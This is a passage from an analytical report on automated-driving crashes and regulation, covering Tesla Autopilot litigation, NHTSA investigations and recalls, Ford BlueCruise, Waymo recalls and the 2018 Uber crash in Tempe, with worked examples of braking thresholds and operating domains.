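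On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Punitive damages made up $200 million of that sum.

Tesla appealed, and several business groups supported it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot at the crash site, was not industry custom in 2019, and that ordinary buyers would not have expected it. This is a weaker defence than arguing that geofencing was impossible, and the NTSB had written in 2017 that existing systems could already determine whether a road suited their operating domain. It had asked Tesla to use this capability.

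Tesla's argument about causation is harder to answer. McGee was overriding Autopilot, with his foot on the accelerator and one hand on the wheel. He was also searching for his phone, and might have run the stop sign in any car. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If he looked away because he trusted Autopilot, blocking it on that street might have kept his eyes on the road.

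The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

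Even if the verdict stands, it will not establish that a manufacturer must geofence a Level 2 system. The jury also heard that the car should have monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane, so the missing geofence was one of several grounds for finding Tesla liable.

### Outside the domain, facing a foreseeable hazard

The Delray Beach crash clearly happened outside Autopilot's declared operating domain, as did the one on the two-lane street in Key Largo. The Williston crash was also outside it, though this depends on giving the manual's passage about ramps more weight than its looser references to highways. The Warrenton crash was outside it too if Tesla's manual still excluded cross traffic in 2023.

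Trucks turn across rural highways every day, and any competent driver expects it. The industry had known since at least 2011 that emergency braking could not handle crossing vehicles, and by 2016 BMW was telling owners that its cruise control did not slow down for them. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain how it had dealt with misuse, and found that the company had considered, while developing Autopilot, that people might use it outside its preferred environments.

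The Williston and Delray Beach crashes therefore happened outside Autopilot's operating domain and involved a foreseeable hazard. Tesla claims that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems. If that were so, the cars would have been inside their domain, but the trailers would still have been a known hazard that Autopilot did not handle.

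## Stopped emergency vehicles and other stationary objects

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas running on Autopilot or its cruise control crashed 16 times into stopped emergency and road maintenance vehicles. These vehicles were large, and many had their lights flashing. All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, according to *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary by NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot for this kind of road, unlike the roads with cross traffic where the Florida cars met turning trucks.

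### Why stationary objects are hard to detect

As with the crossing trailers, the software cannot use closing speed to tell a stopped fire engine from a sign or a bridge. It has to rely on position, which radar measures coarsely. At 100 metres, a one-degree error in direction shifts an object's measured position sideways by about 1.7 metres, nearly half the width of a highway lane, so a sign on the verge can appear to be in the car's path. A radar that does not measure height also cannot distinguish a bridge over the road from a truck on it.

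Some manufacturers handle this by making the car ignore stationary objects at high speed. Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is going faster than 65 mph, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, which includes a car that broke down before the Ford arrived but not one that brakes to a halt in front of it. Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about the effect of sudden braking on the traffic behind. False alarms are more likely at long range, which is where a fast car has to decide whether to brake if it is to stop in time.

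A camera can help only if its software recognises the object. Crews often park a fire engine at an angle to shield people working behind it, so an approaching camera doesn't get a straight rear or side view. NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its system detected vehicles in this position, along with flashing lights, flares, cones and reflective vests, and how low light affected detection.

Traffic ahead can also hide the obstacle. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), 60 metres apart, and the driver in front changes lane 45 metres short of a stopped van. The van comes into view 105 metres ahead of the second car. Hard braking from that speed takes 75 metres, which leaves the software 30 metres, or one second, to detect the van, work out that it is in the lane and apply the brakes. Cruise control that had been matching the speed of the car in front may also accelerate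 towards the driver's set speed once that car moves away.

### When to brake on uncertain evidence

Software rarely knows for certain whether an echo comes from a stopped vehicle. If *p* is the probability that there is a real obstacle in the car's path, the car should brake when

***p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm**

The left side is the expected loss from carrying on, and the right side is the expected loss from braking. The vehicle should therefore brake when *p* is greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed obstacle.

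The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, because it may kill someone, and a false alarm does 10. The car should then brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. But very few stationary radar echoes come from an obstacle. Suppose only one in 100,000 comes from a vehicle stopped in the lane, and the radar picks up a pattern that is 100 times as likely to appear when the echo comes from such a vehicle as when it comes from anything else. The probability of an obstacle is still only about 0.1%, too low to justify braking. If the camera independently supplies evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to about 9%.

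| Evidence and assumptions (invented numbers) | *p* | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | Carry on |
| Radar and camera | 9% | 91 | 9 | Brake |
| Radar and camera, and the designer assumes that the driver will deal with 99 misses in 100 | 9% | 0.9 | 9 | Carry on |

The last row shows why Level 2 systems are a special case. If the designer counts on the driver to brake, they will assign a small loss to a miss by the software, and the car will brake only when the probability of an obstacle is at least 50%. But if drivers deal with only half of the misses, the average loss per miss is 500 units, and the car should brake at a probability of about 2%. A designer who overestimates drivers will therefore set the threshold much too high.

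Manufacturers don't necessarily calculate costs in this way, but they do set thresholds. Ford's software gives each detected vehicle a confidence level from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. Confidence tends to rise as the car gets closer, so a high threshold delays braking as well as preventing some of it. (Uber chose to delay braking explicitly in its test cars, to avoid reacting to false alarms.)

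### Culver City and Mountain View

The earliest crash on NHTSA's list happened on 22 January 2018 in Culver City, California. A 2014 Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, with Autopilot on. A fire engine was parked across the lane at the scene of an earlier crash. The vehicle ahead moved over to avoid it. The Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph.

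The car was travelling at 31 mph, slow enough to stop in a little over 50 feet with hard braking. It was also within Autopilot's declared domain, since Interstate 405 has ramps, a central divider and no cross traffic. Any competent driver expects to come across a stopped fire engine sooner or later, so the crash was a known case that the system did not handle.

Two months later, on 23 March 2018, the 38-year-old driver of a Model X died in a crash in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot engaged. The car was travelling south on US Highway 101 in daylight, in a carpool lane next to a left-hand exit. A gore, a triangle of pavement that is not meant for traffic, lay between the two lanes and widened as they separated. A concrete barrier stood at its far end, with a crash attenuator that crumples to absorb an impact.

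The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the Tesla's data. At first the Tesla was following 83 feet behind another car at about 65 mph. Autosteer turned the wheel left, towards the gore, 5.9 seconds before impact. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the Tesla was entirely inside the gore, and its cruise control no longer detected the car ahead, which had stayed in its lane. The Tesla then began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the attenuator at 71 mph without braking or giving a collision warning.

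The vision software failed to keep track of the lane, which put the car in the gore, and the collision avoidance systems then did not detect the attenuator. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed them to detect such an object. The car was 375 feet from the attenuator when it began to accelerate. Hard braking from 62 mph takes about 210 feet, so a system that recognised the attenuator at that point could have stopped the car in time.

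The driver did not react, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. He would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working, but another crash had wrecked it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it.

The car was on the right type of road for its declared domain, but the lane markings may not have met Tesla's conditions. In a message shown before drivers enabled Autosteer, Tesla said that it required clear lane markings and told them not to use it where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". Investigators who drove the route afterwards photographed a faded lane line, and the inside of the gore had no stripes, though the NTSB concluded that the missing stripes probably did not contribute. The steering error may therefore have happened just outside the domain. The failure to detect the attenuator did not depend on the markings, because the system was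 not designed to detect attenuators on any road. Barriers are common at highway exits, so this was another known case that the system did not handle.

The NTSB responded by asking NHTSA to extend its consumer crash-avoidance tests to common obstacles such as traffic safety hardware and vehicles seen from the side. It also criticised NHTSA for waiting for problems to occur instead of addressing them in advance.

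### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot crashes

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, of 11 Tesla crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. Most happened after dark. NHTSA noted that crews had marked the scenes with vehicle lights, flares, cones and in some cases an illuminated arrow board. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had added six crashes and removed one in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic with its lights off, leaving 16. It counted 15 injuries and one death in those crashes.

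In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 820 feet in that time, far more than it needs to stop. Yet in most of the crashes, forward collision warnings sounded only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. Where either system activated, the car did detect something, but too late to avoid the crash. This fits a system that brakes only when it is highly confident, though NHTSA did not publish sensor data that would show when the software first registered each vehicle.

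The drivers mostly complied with the cars' attention checks. In nine of the 11 crashes with detailed data, the car gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact. The cars had detected hands on the wheel, but none of the 11 drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before the crash. Drivers could satisfy Tesla's check by holding the wheel, even if they weren't watching the road.

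NHTSA also looked at a wider set of 191 crashes. It excluded 85 because another vehicle or another outside factor was responsible, or because there was too little evidence. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be that the driver had used Autopilot where the manual warned of limitations, for example on roads other than limited-access highways or in rain, snow or ice. In about half of the 106, the main factor was that the driver intervened too late, ineffectively or not at all. Some of the crashes outside the first group may also have happened outside the operating domain, since the agency sorted crashes by their main factor.

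The final analysis, published in April 2024, covered 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, 489 of these turned out to be unrelated, another vehicle's fault or impossible to assess. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, a person or an object in its path.
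- In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel, and the car drifted out of its lane.

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In only eight was it visible for less than two seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

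These figures are strong evidence about drivers but weaker evidence about perception, because the software may not have been able to recognise a hazard for the full five seconds that a person could see it. The frontal group also mixes stopped vehicles with moving ones, including the trailer in Warrenton, and the analysis does not separate crashes inside the declared domain from those outside it. Some crashes are probably missing too, because Tesla's automatic reports were mostly limited to crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

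The 16 crashes that started the investigation happened on the type of road the manual specifies, and emergency vehicles stopped on a highway are a familiar hazard. Poor visibility or faded markings may have put individual cars outside another of the manual's limits, but NHTSA does not report this for the group. Most of these crashes therefore look like known cases that the system failed to handle and an inattentive driver failed to correct.

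### Recall 23V-838

After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 vehicles across every Tesla model sold with any version of Autopilot. Tesla concluded that its controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the system, and sent out a software update.

The update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks on the driver, including extra ones outside controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to the recall notice as quoted by Teslarati. Autosteer still worked outside those highways, so the enforced domain remained wider than the one in the manual. The announced changes did not include better detection of stopped vehicles, so Tesla was still relying on drivers to catch what the software missed.

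On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether Tesla's recall remedy worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) on the query cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, and notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also asked why Tesla had released other relevant updates without making them part of the recall.

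In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could not find any difference between updated and older cars in when driver warnings began, according to a letter quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Twenty crashes in about four months do not by themselves show that the update failed, because some crashes would be expected even if the update had reduced their number. The test result is more direct evidence, but it applies only when the camera cannot see the driver.

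NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8%, as having received the update by the end of 2025. The query appears to be still open as of October 2026, so it is not yet settled whether the update was an adequate remedy.

### Teslas that braked for nothing

During its investigation of Teslas that failed to brake, NHTSA also investigated sudden braking for no visible reason, which became known as phantom braking. It opened this investigation, PE22-002, on 16 February 2022 after 314 owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had complained of the problem. The investigation covered Autopilot, its cruise control and Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, but not automatic emergency braking, which works separately.

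In a typical report, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with nothing in the lane ahead. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means decelerating at about 3.4 metres per second squared, a little harder than comfortable braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator and kept going. Many said it was sunny and there were shadows on the road.

Tesla's switch to cameras alone may help explain the braking for shadows. Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched this change. Radar receives no echo from a shadow, so a system that required both sensors to agree should not brake for one. Removing the radar eliminated false echoes from bridges, but also a check on the camera's mistakes. The agency did not say that the change caused the braking, and some complaints followed news coverage of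 the problem.

By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it and Tesla had received reports of about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates. NHTSA found no collisions. Tesla had released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency took no action, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

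These figures, compared with the 14 deaths in frontal crashes, suggest that brief, moderate braking for a false alarm does much less harm than failing to brake for a real obstacle. The two investigations covered different cars and periods, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The figures also don't show that hard braking to a standstill would be as harmless, because the cars in PE22-002 slowed only partly and their drivers soon overrode them. But they do weaken the case for a system that does nothing until it is nearly certain. A car could slow moderately when it first detects signs of an obstacle, and brake hard only once the evidence is stronger. Slowing from 70 to 55 mph cuts the distance needed to stop by almost 40%.

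### Ford BlueCruise on mapped highways

Two crashes in 2024 show what happens when a manufacturer does enforce a limit on road type. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with a hands-free mode that works only on Blue Zones, limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. A camera checks that the driver is looking at the road. (BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel and has no restriction on road type.)

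On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 pm, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. On 3 March, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph and pushed it into a broken-down Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stationary cars died. Neither Ford braked or steered away. In both crashes, as in Culver City, another car had just swerved around the stationary car. A witness in San Antonio estimated that she had changed lanes 5 to 15 seconds before the impact.

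The San Antonio car did not save a record of what its sensors detected, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB published the Philadelphia car's sensor readings at 0.2-second intervals.

| Time before impact | What the combined camera and radar data showed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right, with confidence 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
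| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with confidence 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | The same vehicle 26 feet ahead, with confidence 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Toyota Corolla passing in the next lane. The Elantra did not appear in the data until 0.4 seconds before impact, and its confidence level stayed at 0, below the 5 required for emergency braking. The car requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second. Its camera had recorded the Elantra one second before the crash, about 100 feet away and apparently with a person standing beside it, so the failure was in detection rather than sensing.

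A Mach-E at 72 mph needs nearly 290 feet to stop even with hard braking, so one second of warning would not have been enough. The car would have had to recognise the Elantra almost three seconds ahead. At the work zone's limit of 45 mph, it would have needed about 110 feet to stop, and the NTSB concluded that at that speed it would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

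Both drivers failed to supervise the system. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds and spent most of the rest looking at the screen showing his navigation. A single 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset the distraction timer. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone held in front of the windscreen, so the monitoring camera recorded her as watching the road. The NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond first among the causes of each crash. In San Antonio, it named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it named speeding and Ford's failure to link its speed-limiting feature properly to BlueCruise.

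Both cars were inside the domain under Ford's conditions. Both roads were Blue Zones, and both speeds were below the 80 mph maximum for hands-free driving. Roadworks did not rule out BlueCruise unless they closed the lanes or made them too narrow, and the lanes in Philadelphia were still wide enough. The driver there was exceeding the speed limit by 27 mph, but Ford did not require drivers to obey the limit to use the system. Its optional speed-limiting feature allowed drivers to set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph.

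According to the manual, the collision warning and emergency braking systems had limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. This passage describes a weakness in detection and does not limit where or when anyone may use the system, so it does not exclude the crashes from the operating domain. Drivers also cannot check in advance for unlit cars, which are hard to see at night. At least one rear lamp on the Honda seems to have been lit, and it is unclear whether the Elantra's lights were on.

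Ford knew about the hazard. Its cruise control disregarded stationary vehicles above 65 mph, but hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, emergency braking was the only automated function left to stop the car, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to reach the confidence needed to brake in conditions like these. The manual did not mention the 65 mph rule, and drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. Both crashes were therefore known cases that the system did not handle. The limit on road type worked as intended but did not prevent them.

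Ford stressed that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. That is consistent with the investigation, because the system worked as Ford had designed it to. But it is a weak defence under a standard such as ISO 21448, which covers designs that are hazardous even when nothing malfunctions.

The NTSB asked Ford to make emergency braking mandatory when BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles and to allow less speeding. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines tying a system's maximum speed to what the system can detect. This would narrow the operating domain, so a car that could not reliably stop for a stationary vehicle at 75 mph would not drive itself at that speed. A recent federal safety standard also covers emergency braking for stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night. WardsAuto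 reports that NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

### Waymo's recalls over a pole, gates and chains

Waymo's taxis have no driver to intervene when the system misses an object. Even with lidar, they have hit stationary objects, though with less serious consequences. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. Nobody was hurt. Poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road and without a kerb (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*).

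Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted, states that a collision could occur only if four things were true together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface where the car could drive.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
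- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while it was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The report does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A driverless car needs such an estimate to avoid stopping for harmless objects such as plastic bags. If so, the software detected the pole but then misjudged what kind of object it was and badly underestimated the harm of hitting it. In the braking rule, this would mean that *p* was high but the harm assigned to a miss was far too low.

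Waymo corrected both the software and the map. It wrote that the new map data would meet its specifications by including a hard edge near such poles, which suggests that the old map did not meet them. The collision was probably still inside the car's domain, although one could argue otherwise if the domain required an accurate map. The map is part of Waymo's driving system, and the recall lists it as a component, so an error in it is a fault in the vehicle's equipment rather than a condition of the road. The taxi had driven itself into the alley, and Waymo did not claim that it should not have been there. Utility poles are also common beside alleys.

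A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded, but does not specify which applied to each collision.

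A chain is hard to detect even with lidar. Lidar beams spaced 0.1 degrees apart, for example, are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a thin chain across a driveway can fall between two of them. A gate is large enough to detect, but the software must also determine whether it is open, closed or moving.

Waymo's report does not describe the operating domain at the sites of these collisions, so it is uncertain whether every declared condition held. According to the report, Waymo had already identified chains and gates as an area for improvement and was working on software updates when NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. The main update reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. If the cars were inside their domain, the collisions were known cases that the software did not yet handle, and they continued for months after Waymo recognised the problem. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly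 reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but did not claim to have eliminated them.

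## Objects whose class or motion is misjudged, and the 2018 Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away, which left ample room to stop. By contrast, the Ford in Philadelphia registered the stationary car it hit only in the last half second. Uber's software tracked the woman until impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and determined too late that she was in the car's path.

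The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added lidar, radars, cameras and driving software. Uber wanted the car to drive itself on mapped routes, so it was in effect a Level 4 prototype. An Uber employee, called the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on data from the car's computers.

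### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling north on North Mill Avenue, in the right-hand of two through lanes. The woman was walking from its left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. The table shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
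|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Static after each switch; along the left lane when the class stays the same |
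| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Unchanged; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

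The car was traveling at 39 mph when the operator turned the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact. It had already lost some speed because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Sensing and detection worked, with the lidar detecting the woman about 100 metres away, close to the limit of its stated range. The errors began with classification and carried over into tracking, path prediction and motion planning. For example, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a fixed object and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

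### How the software lost track of her movement

The software predicted an object's path from the object's tracking history and a "goal", meaning the usual behaviour of objects in its class. It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane.

When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that predictions for the relabelled object depended only on its new class. The software usually treated the woman as static just after a change. It also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as static, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

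The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate from their observed movement to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians.

Two of the woman's positions, less than two seconds apart, were enough to predict the conflict while the car was still 243 feet away. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and roughly 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left through lane. At that pace, about 6 feet per second, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and reach the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The software found her partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. The 1.6-second estimate uses approximate positions and assumes she walked straight across.

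The software mispredicted her path even when it had a tracking history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the recorded class was "bicycle" throughout, so the software had up to a second of history in which she moved about 6 feet sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned to bicycles apparently outweighed the movement it had observed, although the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on many more factors than its timeline includes. Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough unless the software also gave it more weight.

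A goal of crossing mid-block would not have helped by itself either, because the software would have assigned it only to an object it had labelled a pedestrian. The NTSB's explanation of why the software never gave her that label is not entirely clear. One passage attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which suggests that her location affected the label. According to another, the software could identify pedestrians in such places but would not assign them the goal of crossing. Her appearance may also have contributed, since a person walking beside a bicycle has some features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

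Darkness may have made the cameras less useful. The pedestrian becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than it appears in video from a separate dashboard camera, so the recordings don't reliably show what a person could have seen.

Discarding an object's position history when its label changes can be reasonable, because the tracker may have matched the new box to the wrong object, and the old positions would then give a false speed. But the label can also change because the software cannot reliably classify a single object. If the software then treats that object as new and motionless, it loses its best evidence of movement when the class is least reliable.

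### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required either of two things:

- a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.71 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity)
- a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed, where jerk is the rate at which the deceleration changes

In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The same trade-off had led other manufacturers to ignore some stationary objects. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous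 mode, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. If the hazard remained when the delay ended, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without using full braking to make the impact less severe.

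This left few situations in which the car would brake hard after the delay. An emergency required more braking than the limits allowed, and another second of driving towards an obstacle increases the braking needed. The collision could become avoidable again only if the obstacle moved or the software revised its estimate of the danger. In Tempe neither happened in time, and the car covered about 19 of the last 22 metres before impact during the delay.

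### What braking could have achieved at 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). Allowing for the speed it lost before the impact, it was then about 22 metres from the point of impact.

At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, stopping would have taken 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, which was too far. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres and might just have stopped in time.

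Both figures assume that the brakes reach full force immediately, but the jerk limit let deceleration rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second. After 1.2 seconds the car would have been decelerating at 6 metres per second squared and would have slowed by ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 metres per second. It would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching her |
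|---|---|---|
| What the car did | – | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 40 m | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 27 m | 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | 21 m | Stops about a metre short |

These rough estimates leave out the delay between a command and the brakes' response, and the slight deceleration already under way before the turn. They also assume the woman stayed at the point of impact, although any slowing would have given her more time to walk clear. The one-metre margin in the last row is smaller than the likely error.

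Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have made only a modest difference, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak. Recognising the danger earlier would have helped much more. When the software predicted, 2.5 seconds before impact, that a bicycle would continue along the left lane, the car was roughly 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits.

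### Inside the declared domain

Uber had set limits for testing in Tempe, and the conditions that night met all of them.

| Condition | Uber's limit | At the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mapped test routes | Second lap of an 11.2-mile mapped loop |
| Speed | 45 mph | 44.8 mph at most during the approach |
| Road type | Urban and rural roads, excluding highways | City street with a 45 mph limit |
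| Light | Day, twilight or night | Night, with street lighting |
| Weather | No heavy rain or snow | No rain or snow |
| Surface | Dry or wet, without accumulated snow | Dry |

The software enforced only one of these conditions: it would start only on a mapped route. Operators were responsible for keeping to the others, such as those on weather. Every condition was met in this crash, so the lack of enforcement made no difference.

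These limits came from Uber's own test rules. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test. Under a state order issued 17 days before the crash, only developers testing without anyone in the car had to submit a written statement. The public therefore had no filing to check the domain against before the crash.

The NTSB writes that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's operating domain did not exclude such pedestrians, so the omission was a gap in detection and response.

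Uber had foreseen the hazard of people crossing there. It trained operators to look for people crossing mid-block, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The operator in the crash and others told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during testing. The fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times, though trips without a serious collision prove little about events that occur on very few trips.

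There were also reasons to expect pedestrians to cross at the site. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south. The wide median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and four signs telling people not to cross. In a 24-hour count near the site in June 2018, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. No pedestrian had been hurt on that stretch in the previous ten years, but the signs show that the city expected people to try to cross.

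The crash was therefore a known kind of case that the system failed to handle. The woman's bicycle made her harder to classify, but the car still had to yield to a person walking across its lane.

### The Volvo braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, marketed as City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set these to switch off whenever its own system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

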